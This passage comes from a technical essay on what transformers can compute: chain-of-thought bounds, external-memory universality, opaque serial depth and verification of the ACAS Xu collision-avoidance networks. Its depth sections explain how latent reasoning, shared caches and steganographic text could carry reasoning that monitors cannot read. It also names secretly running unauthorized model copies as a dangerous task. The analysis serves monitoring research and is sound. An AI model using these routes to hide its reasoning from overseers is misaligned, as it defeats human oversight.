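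Their experiments are consistent with it, however. They trained small four-layer transformers on graphs with up to five sections. Models trained on full searches, including wrong turns, solved the largest graphs perfectly. Models trained only on shortest paths found a valid path in 0.0% of cases, in line with the 1-in-768 chance of guessing every turn correctly. Three open models of about 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, and voting helped only after that point. Once the chains were long enough, extra parallel runs became the more efficient way to improve accuracy further.

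The million-step Towers of Hanoi system of Meyerson and colleagues used both parallel and sequential calls. Parallel votes made each move reliable, but the system solved the puzzle because it passed each new position to the next call. We can therefore infer little about what a system can compute from a limit on its total number of calls, unless we also limit how many can run in sequence.

Adding layers is more efficient than adding chain-of-thought steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to compose n permutations or to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, while the same number of steps leaves the model in TC0. A layer updates the numbers at every position at once, whereas a step adds a single token. A deeper network can therefore combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. It composes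 1,024 permutations in ten rounds, while composing them one at a time in a chain of thought takes 1,024 steps.

A chain of polynomially many steps can solve the hardest problems in P, which networks whose depth grows with log n cannot solve unless another widely believed conjecture is false. Steps are also easier to add than layers, because adding layers normally means training a new network, while anyone who can call the model can write a loop. Some experimental models, called looped transformers, repeat a block of layers as often as the input requires. Their depth is not fixed, so the TC0 theorem does not apply to them even in a single pass.

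### How many steps a problem needs

The minimum number of steps a task requires is more useful for bounding what a whole system can do. If a scaffold allows fewer steps than that, and something outside the model enforces the limit, the system cannot do the task by reasoning in text.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for models with unique hard attention. One problem it covers is parity, which asks whether a string of N bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. A model can solve parity in N steps by writing down the parity so far after each bit. The paper proves that no chain that solves it can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

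The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a much shorter chain exists. Some of the input bits can then be fixed so that every number inside the network depends on only a few of the bits still free. Fixing those few bits for each token in the chain determines the whole chain, including the answer. Because the chain is short, a large share of the bits remain free. Flipping any one of them changes the true parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some inputs. The proof does not depend on any conjecture about complexity classes.

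The same method gives minimums for other problems:

- The middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers takes a number of steps at least proportional to N. The full product can be done in about N log N steps, far fewer than the N² of schoolbook multiplication.
- Finding the median of N numbers takes a number of steps at least proportional to N.
- Deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph takes, in the worst case, a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the list of connections.

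Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so the TC0 theorem does not show that they need any steps at all.

Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left some of the intermediate parities out of the chain. The models succeeded if the chain contained at least about every third one. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input length.

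Suppose researchers proved that a certain model must generate at least N/10 tokens to find the parity of N bits. A system restricted to 10,000 tokens could then not reliably find the parity of more than 100,000 bits. The published bounds leave the constant, here 1/10, unspecified. They also apply to the hardest inputs of each length, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether models with other kinds of attention could use much shorter chains. A tool removes the minimum, since one line of Python can count the 1s.

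The quadratic limit gives a second kind of minimum chain length, which does not depend on unique hard attention. If t steps of reasoning on an input of length n take about (n + t)² operations, a problem that takes a Turing machine n⁴ steps needs a chain of at least about n² tokens. Sikka and Sikka counted operations in a similar way, but for the model's core step rather than the whole chain. This argument gives no minimum for problems that take n² steps or fewer.

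### Fixed input lengths and trained models

All of these results are asymptotic. They describe how requirements grow as inputs get longer, and the sizes involved can be very far from practical. In the argument about short chains, a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible chains of 20 tokens. That number still counts as polynomial in n, but nobody could build a circuit with that many branches.

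The TC0 theorem also doesn't give a length at which a particular network must fail. A single pass can compose four permutations, and many more. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to compose n permutations, where the brackets mean rounding up. A network with 32 layers could handle at least 64, and one with 80 layers at least 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, which is what the formula yields without rounding.) They also show that 32 layers are enough for connectivity in graphs of up to 128 points, but the construction needs n³ filler tokens, or about two million for a graph of that size. These figures show only that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealized transformer. Still, a developer could not use the TC0 theorem to argue that an 80-layer model cannot compose 10,000 permutations in one pass.

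Trained networks fall well short of these constructions in some cases and come close in others. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) found that longer lists of permutations required deeper networks, which is consistent with the TC0 limit. Merrill and Sabharwal later trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of the 60 even permutations of five items. For each depth, they recorded the longest list on which the best network was at least 95% accurate. Their fitted line gives about 23 permutations for six layers and 313 for 24. The length doubled with about every five added layers, close to the four in the formula. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven permutations.

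A problem can lie within the limit and still be hard to learn. Some transformers can compute parity in a single pass, for example, but training rarely finds a solution that works on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues think this is because every bit affects the answer. They saw the same effect in a network trained to multiply 12-digit numbers. The network predicted the first and last digits of the product exactly but was much less accurate on the middle digits, which depend on more of the input.

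The theorems about what transformers cannot express also apply to trained models, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. The positive results, however, show only that some transformer can use a chain of thought to solve every problem in P, not that a given model has learned to do so. A developer who uses the single-pass limit to argue that a system can't do a task therefore needs separate evidence about what the model does with a longer chain.

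*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) closes part of this gap for the permutation problem. It proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track an object through a list of permutations by writing down each result. The trained model works only on lists up to a constant factor longer than those it trained on. But each further round of training on its own solutions to longer lists doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum in the paper's setting.

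## Does external memory remove the limits, and where does the extra power come from?

The context window prevents a single call from using the unlimited chain of thought that gives a transformer the power of a Turing machine. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, starts from the consequence that a deterministic model reading strings of bounded length is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 4,096, there are 10^20,480 possible full contexts. A deterministic model that generates text for long enough must return to an earlier context, and from then on it repeats itself. Finite automata cannot, for example, multiply numbers of arbitrary length.

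Schuurmans showed that memory outside the network removes this limit. He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a dictionary that stores values under names, without changing the model's weights. Together they exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out the computation of any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine.

### One cycle of the simulation

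The machine he chose, U15,2, has 15 states, labelled A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. Its whole program is a table that gives, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. For example, in state A with a 0 under the head, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state B.

The dictionary stores each tape cell under its number, the position of the head under "i" and the next prompt under "op". It also contains one prompt for each state. Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is at cell 42, which contains a 0. One cycle then goes as follows:

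1. The scaffold fetches the prompt stored under "op", which is the prompt for state A.
2. It inserts the tape symbol. The prompt contains a placeholder for the symbol under the head, so the scaffold looks up "i", finds 42, looks up cell 42 and puts a 0 in the placeholder. It also adds some worked examples at the top.
3. It calls the model. The prompt now gives a default action (write 0, move right, go to B), followed by an exception: if 0 equals 1, then write 1, move right and stay in A. The model has to reply with the action that applies, which here is the default.
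4. It parses the reply, using simple pattern matching to find each instruction to store a value or change a counter.
5. It updates the memory. Cell 42 gets a 0, "i" goes up to 43, and "op" now holds the prompt for state B.

The cycle repeats until "op" contains the word "halt".

### Why 29 checks are enough

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans sent each prompt to the model with the temperature at zero, which makes it always choose the most likely token, and all 29 replies were correct.

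The scaffold only ever sends the model 29 different prompts, so testing them all is enough to verify every possible run, however long. Each prompt contains only the instruction for the current state and the symbol in the current cell, while the rest of the tape stays in the dictionary. By induction, the dictionary always matches the machine's tape, head position and state, because every correct reply preserves the match.

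### Universality without the dictionary

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the dictionary and the pattern matching. In their method, extended autoregressive decoding, the model reads the first two symbols of a long string instead of reading the text up to its end. It adds its answer at the far end, then moves forward by one symbol. After one pass through the string, it has written an updated copy that follows the original.

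This process is equivalent to a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 in which rules map the symbols at the front of a string to new symbols at the end. The researchers translated U15,2 into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols and put the rules into a single system prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They then gave the model the left-hand side of each rule, again at temperature zero, and it produced the correct right-hand side every time. Sixteen of the rules produce two symbols instead of one. Without them the string could not grow, and the system would not be universal.

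The string can grow far beyond the context window, so the system still needs external memory to store it and a very simple scaffold to pass it to the model piece by piece.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and verified them on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. They then took untrained networks with random weights and trained only a codebook, which translates between the Lag system's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs, until the network applied every rule correctly. They conclude that training a language model makes it easier to program but adds no computational power. Their experiment still needed training to fit the codebook to the rules, which amounts to a way of writing the program.

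### Which tools add power

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that extend what a model can compute from tools that do not. It studies recurrent models, which read one token at a time and keep all their memory in a fixed-size state. A B-bit state can take at most 2^B values, so such a model is a finite automaton.

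Suppose the model can consult a tool that records whether the input contained an even or odd number of 1s. A slightly larger model could store that bit itself and do without the tool. In general, a model can replace a tool with m possible memory states by storing about log₂ m extra bits. The tool may save effort, but the combined system is still a finite automaton.

An endless tape changes this, even if the tool can only read a cell, write to it and move one cell left or right. For every Turing machine, there is then a small recurrent model that simulates it. Zubić and colleagues conclude that the tool's memory and interface, not the model, determine whether the system gains power. The interface matters because a tool with one bit of memory could be very powerful if nothing restricted how it set that bit. For example, the bit could record whether a given program ever stops, which no Turing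 machine can compute for all programs.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar result for transformers. They fix the number of digits in the network's calculations, whereas most results on chains of thought let the precision grow with the input. With fixed precision, the codes that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. They prove that no such transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. This limit depends on the details of the model, and Qiao and colleagues cite other work that proves some constant-size transformers universal. They then show that fixed-precision transformers become universal when a loop connects them to a memory through simple tools. Each round of the loop carries out one step of a Turing machine.

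### Models that call themselves

A model can also get around a bounded context by splitting a task and calling itself on the parts. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, analyze a model with just two tools, one that opens a fresh context for a subtask and one that closes that context and returns only the answer. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a practical scaffold of this kind, where the model treats a long prompt as part of its environment.

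Suppose a model must decide whether 50 true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions. It sets one variable to true and calls itself on what remains. If that call returns no, it tries false. The search may have to cover 2^50 combinations, but each context contains only the conditions and one partial assignment.

The main theorem shows that recursive models can solve every problem that takes a Turing machine up to 2^O(S(n)) steps, if contexts may grow to a constant multiple of S(n) tokens and calls may nest without limit. Here S(n) can be any context size at least as large as the input length n. One proof turns the Turing machine's run into questions about what the machine was doing at a given step, and each question leads to further questions about the step before. A context needs room only for the input, a step number and a tape position. These numbers take little space,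 since about 100 binary digits are enough to identify one step among 10³⁰.

If contexts can grow only polynomially with the input, a model that never calls itself is limited to P. A model whose calls nest to a fixed depth can solve everything in PSPACE, the problems that need only polynomial memory. With unlimited nesting, it reaches EXPTIME, the problems that take at most 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, while the gap between TC0 and P is a conjecture. The extra power again depends on storage outside the model, because every unfinished context must be stored and there may be exponentially many of them.

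Yang and colleagues also prove that a whole system, however elaborate its scaffold, stays within EXPTIME if each run of the scaffold stores only polynomially many symbols and the tools obey matching limits. This bound excludes very little, because a limit of this form still allows something like 2^1,000 steps when there is room for 1,000 binary digits.

### Does the power belong to the model?

A sceptic can reply that we learn nothing about language models from this. A finite set of rules with an endless tape is a Turing machine, and in the 2023 system a person wrote the rules. Each prompt spelled out the possible actions, so the model only had to decide whether the condition held and copy the right line. The system would still be universal if a table with 29 rows replaced Flan-U-PaLM.

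Schuurmans and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call the 2023 result "weakened" by its reliance on external parsers, which is one reason they removed the parsers. But their proof strengthens the objection, because it implies that extended decoding can make even a 4-gram model universal. A 4-gram model chooses each token by looking up the previous three in a table.

Schuurmans tried to keep the scaffold from doing the computing. He restricted its code to operations that a finite automaton can perform, such as matching patterns, inserting stored text and adding 1 to a counter. Unlimited nesting of insertions would have required more than a finite automaton, so he used at most two levels. Apart from checking for the word "halt", the code never chose between actions. The model was therefore necessary to the system, but a lookup table could have done the same job, so restricting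 the code answers only part of the objection.

A stronger reply is that a claim about harm concerns the whole system. If the system can cause the harm, an inability argument fails, whether the decisive part came from the network, the memory or a programmer. A developer who relies on the finite-automaton limit has to show that nobody will connect the model to a larger memory, even though doing so takes only a few lines of code.

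Universality alone isn't evidence of danger. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, so connecting a model to a dictionary doesn't let someone compute anything they couldn't compute before. The model might add the ability to work out which computation to run, but the 2023 simulation didn't test that, because Schuurmans supplied the whole program.

### Cost, reliability and the missing program

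The objection is right that universality leaves most practical questions open, starting with running time. The 2023 system makes one call to a very large model for each step of the Turing machine. At one call per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years. The 2024 system can be far slower. On a string of n symbols, moving the head one cell to the left takes 2n calls, and moving it one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls. For a string of 1,000 symbols, one move to the right takes about a billion calls.

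Recursion can require just as much computation. Yang and colleagues note that repeated questions increase the total unless the system stores earlier answers, which their basic model does not do. If every call led to two more, going back 50 steps would take about 10¹⁵ calls. In a related argument about code interpreters, *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model may be able to solve a problem by reasoning in text, yet need more tokens than any feasible budget allows.

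The proofs also require every reply to be correct. Schuurmans could check all 29 prompts, but an agent on an open-ended task receives prompts that nobody has checked. Qiao and colleagues tested a loop much like the one in their theorem on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. One call chose the next operator, another did that calculation, and ordinary code wrote the result back into the expression. With GLM4.5-air, the loop made 126 mathematical errors, compared with 341 when the model answered in a single call, but failures from cut-off or badly formatted replies rose from 11 to 90. The loop helped most on long expressions and sometimes did worse on short ones, because a single wrong step makes the answer wrong.

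Yang and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters to solve true-or-false puzzles recursively. It got 95% of medium puzzles right but only 64% of hard ones. It had not trained on hard puzzles, and guessing would score 50%. Their theorem, like those on chains of thought, guarantees only that suitable weights exist.

A universal machine also needs a program, and the theorems don't provide a way to find one for a given task. Even the simple program of 2023 took effort. Some language models never gave the right replies, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions, so he rewrote them all as "if, then". Lewandowski and colleagues found their system prompt by automated trial and error, with feedback on the rules the model got wrong.

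Lewandowski and colleagues argue that language models have no inherent computational limit, so when they fail reasoning tests, it is because nobody has found the right prompt. Their theorem removes one reason to think such failures are permanent, but it doesn't estimate how hard it is to find the right prompt.

Real memory is also finite, so every deployed agent is still a finite automaton. But with a one-gigabyte notes file, it can have more than 2^8,000,000,000 states, and the limit rules out only computations that need more storage than that. Only an extremely tight cap on memory would rule out long multiplication, because the running total for two twenty-digit numbers never needs more than 40 digits.

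## Which single-pass limit survives many calls?

Loops and memory can overcome the limits described so far because those limits concern what a model can compute. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between readable steps. A scaffold that carries text from call to call only adds readable steps, so it cannot lengthen that chain. If one pass takes at most 5,000 operations in sequence, a run of 10,000 calls still contains no unwritten chain longer than 5,000 operations.

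### Counting the depth of a network

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines the measure in terms of circuits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, because otherwise a huge lookup table could make a long computation count as a short one.

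To measure a whole system, the researchers join the circuits for all its passes into one large circuit and mark some points in it as readable, always including the inputs and outputs. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. The counting algorithm starts at each readable point and works back through the operations that produced it, following the deepest branch until it reaches another readable point. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because gates can add the numbers in pairs, round by round.

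Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

- The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, for one multiplication and the replacement step.
- The second has a depth of 4, for one multiplication, two rounds of addition to combine four products, and the replacement step.
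- The output has a depth of 3, for one multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The total depth is 9. Neurons in the same layer work in parallel, so a wider layer adds depth only through longer sums. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the total depth would be 25.

For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bound ranges from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. For the smaller of these, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context length adds only eight operations.

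### Why extra passes add no depth

Ordinary transformers have an unreadable channel between passes: a cache of activations, the numbers the network computed internally for earlier tokens, which they keep to avoid repeating work. But each layer reads only the cached results of the layer below it. A path through the cache can therefore reach a later token only by moving up a layer, and after the top layer it has to go through a token. In a 60-layer network, an unreadable path can cross at most 60 layers, however long the reply is.

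Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for this depth in a standard transformer. Their version of the measure comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. For L layers, a width of d numbers per token and a context of S tokens, the depth is about

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens, the base-2 logarithms of width and context are 13 and 20, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. With a context of about a thousand tokens, the depth would be 4,740.

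The depth figure depends on the counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several in the DeepMind version. They get a depth of 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same network. They therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counted the same way.

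A high count doesn't always mean more room for hidden reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two repeated normalizations in each of 61 layers add 12,200 to the count. Each normalization handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. The error is on the safe side because it overstates what the model could do without writing.

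Depth also grows slowly as models get larger. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per pass, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing at its recent rate.

### What counts as readable

The DeepMind definition leaves the choice of readable points to the user. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find at a given point, and whether training pushed the content there towards human language. Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgment with conditions on the design and the training plan:

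- Pre-training, the first stage of training, taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The developer has not added other kinds of output, such as new tokens without a human meaning.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data, for example as an encoding of another network's activations.

The conditions also rule out training that directly adjusts the output of one pass, by small continuous changes, to make it more useful to the next pass. A developer can check all the conditions before training begins.

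Calculated depth can depend heavily on whether intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on both the tokens and a list of numbers for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 608,016 if these intermediate states count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

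Engels and colleagues reduced the numbers at each position to the eight most likely tokens without lowering the model's benchmark scores. Many of those tokens were guesses at the final text, but others had no clear meaning, especially late in the process, when the model was already confident of its first choice. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the states as unreadable because pre-training gave the states no clear correspondence to human language. They expect attempts to interpret such states to become less effective as models grow.

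The two groups also disagree about methods that feed the model a weighted blend of several possible tokens instead of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the blend readable because it still consists of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a new kind of input, so on their view a thousand steps of this reasoning would have a thousand times the depth of one pass.

### Systems that pass on text

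The multiplication program's notes file contains text, so the system's opaque serial depth is the same after two hundred rounds as after one. This holds even though the system can then do things that a single pass cannot.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, the depth also doesn't increase when an agent stores memories as text or replaces a long history with a written summary to continue in a fresh context. Nor does it increase when agents send each other text. A message may start a long chain of work by other agents, but each agent passes its work to the next as text.

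Outsiders cannot always check that a system works this way. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a feature that shortens long conversations by replacing earlier content with an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". It also calls the item a summary, but does not specify whether it contains text or activations. Encrypted text would be hidden from customers but would add no depth, whereas activations could extend an unreadable chain each time the conversation is shortened.

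Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the depths of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to let third parties verify the figures. It also asks them to disclose whether memories or messages between agents consist of activations.

### Systems that pass on activations

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token. Each step adds the depth of a whole pass. For the 60-layer model above, 1,000 steps give a depth of 1,000 × 5,340, or 5.34 million. Writing ordinary text at the same time does not reduce this depth, because the longest chain can still run through the internal states.

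Opaque memory has the same effect over a longer period. If a model can read stored activations, process them further and write the result back, every call can extend the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the number of layers, the width and the length of the text then give no bound. Capping the number of writes would restore a bound, but they think that bound would probably be too high to give any assurance. With 10,000 calls that each add one pass, the 60-layer model could reach 53.4 million.

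When opaque messages connect separate agents, the depth depends on the longest chain of messages. Depth is less informative when agents work in parallel. Redwood Research warns that agents might communicate by sharing parts of their caches while the depth barely increases. If each agent reads another's activations only at the matching layer, a path still has to move up through the layers, so it cannot become much longer. But a great deal of information could pass between the agents without any readable text.

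For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation in any group of models connected without readable text. Connecting a thousand agents through their caches could multiply this total by a thousand.

### When the cache lets information flow back down

A looped transformer that repeats its whole pass four times per token has four times the depth, but that depth is still a fixed bound. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* endorses the view that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

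That comparison assumes that information in the cache only moves upwards. Some ways of sharing the cache break this assumption, a point made in an argument that circulated in September 2026. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes one for a looped model. To save memory, the model reuses a limited number of cache slots per token in rotation. With 16 slots, the 17th repetition overwrites the result of the first.

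Suppose the model runs 32 repetitions per token. The first repetition for the next token reads the first slot, which now holds a result from the 17th repetition for the previous token. The model builds on that result for another 16 repetitions and stores the outcome in the same slot for the following token. Over 1,000 tokens, this chain can grow to about 16,000 repetitions, although each token gets only 32. The model could write meaningless filler while the chain continued in the cache. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth of such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

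The sharing needed no further training and did not lower the model's score on a conversation test. An engineer trying to save memory could therefore remove the bound without changing any weights. The same paper describes a second shortcut, which starts each token from the previous token's final internal state and also creates an unreadable path through the whole reply.

The design permits these paths, but the experiments do not show that the model used them to reason. Its internal states followed similar trajectories from different starting points, which suggests that it retained little from the state it received. Another model could be trained to retain more.

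OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues quote this statement, which could refer to the depth for one token or for a whole reply. The two depths are nearly the same with an ordinary cache but could differ by a factor of thousands with a shared one.

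### What a low depth leaves open

Opaque serial depth limits unwritten reasoning, so it is a poor measure of what the system can achieve. The 60-layer model could write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and carry out up to 53.4 million operations in sequence while its opaque serial depth stayed at 5,340. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want this combination of long reasoning and short unreadable stretches.

An inability argument therefore needs more than a low opaque serial depth, which is more useful in an argument about monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues expect some dangerous tasks, such as secretly running unauthorized copies of a model inside a company, to need a lot of sequential planning. A model with a low depth would have to write much of that planning down, where a monitor could find it. But we don't know how many planning steps a depth of 5,340 gates allows, and one pass can also do an enormous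 amount of work in parallel. Tests without a chain of thought give more direct evidence of what a particular model can do in one stretch.

The count also excludes tools, because Sheffield and colleagues do not treat a computer that the model uses through tool calls as part of the AI system. A Python program can run for a billion steps without changing the depth, even if the model could not have done the calculation itself.

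Finally, text can become uninformative while the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count garbled reasoning as readable if it meets their conditions, because nobody can know before training how legible it will be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect them. A model that learned to do this could carry a secret chain of reasoning through thousands of passes, and the measure would still count every token as a break in the chain.

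One way to look for hidden content is to paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model still performs as well. A drop in performance may indicate hidden content, but it may also have another cause, such as the loss of words that expressed doubt. The result also applies only to the model tested, whereas the bound on depth follows from the architecture and holds for any weights.

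## Do formally verified properties of a network hold once it acts in a loop?

Unlike a bound on depth, a formally verified property applies only to one network with specific weights, over a stated set of inputs. The best-documented test of such proofs in a closed loop, where a network's outputs change its later inputs, comes from aircraft collision avoidance.

### Bounds on a network with two neurons

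Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Both neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero.

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Interval bound propagation computes the range of values each neuron can take over all these inputs at once. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, which holds because the output is |x|. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, although they cannot both be positive for the same x.

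Splitting the range solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the second neuron gives 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the output again lies between 0 and 1. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier on a network wired this way. (They describe its output as equal to its input, which is true only when the input is not negative.)

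Splitting can be slow, because n ReLUs may produce 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. But their verifier often had to split only about 10% of the neurons.

The two-neuron network can be run in a loop, with ordinary code doubling its output, subtracting 1 and feeding the result back as the next x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it always stays in that range. But interval bounds give an upper limit of 3 after one round, 7 after two and 2,047 after ten, because every round doubles the existing error and adds a new one. Stacking ten such layers in a single deep network would loosen the bounds in the same way.

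Splitting in every round keeps the bounds exact, but ten rounds can produce 1,024 cases. An inductive invariant requires much less computation here, because a single split shows that any value between −1 and 1 leads to another value in that range, which covers every round.

### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, and researchers trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Once a second, one network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical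 separation determine which network runs.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of this prototype. The verifier proved that none of the 42 networks tested for one property ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft at high speed. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when a much slower intruder is far away. The verifier proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four.

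Two of the ten properties were false on some networks. One failed on 35 of 36 networks, a result the researchers later judged acceptable. The other failed on the only network tested, confirming a discrepancy with the original table that simulations had already shown. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that their verifier used floating-point arithmetic, and rounding errors meant that even the successful proofs were not strict guarantees.

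Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, and none implies that the aircraft stay apart. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advisories avoids collisions, and left that to future work.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up this question under assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately, the intruder flies straight, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. The real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

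Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. They count two aircraft as colliding if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. They divide all such states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because each advisory produces a simple, known motion.
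3. They round the earlier states to points on a grid and run the networks on every point. They keep only the states in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. They repeat the process from those states until none remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's operating range.

A search that reaches this distance has found a path from a normal starting state to a collision. If every search runs out of states first, the system is safe, provided it rounds its inputs in the same way.

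The method usually found a path to a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed such paths on the original system without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four cases in detail:

| Drone's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. |
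| 114 | 1,100 | The drone was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept ordering a right turn until the collision. Stopping a few seconds earlier would probably have avoided it. |
| 111 | 390 | Shortly before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°, which is the same direction. |

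In the second case, most of the advisories were for a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second. Over 54 seconds, they turned the drone by almost 90 degrees and caused a collision that would not have happened without the system.

Random simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and the fastest drone in any resulting collision flew at 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at equal altitude with a drone flying at 882 feet per second.

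### Why the collisions refuted no proof

None of these collisions contradicts what Katz and colleagues proved. Their two properties about an intruder directly ahead apply only above a minimum drone speed, which is 980 feet per second for one and 1,000 for the other. In the four cases above, the drone flew at 964 or slower. The proofs therefore did not cover the inputs the networks received, which is the first of the three ways a single-call property can fail to extend to a run.

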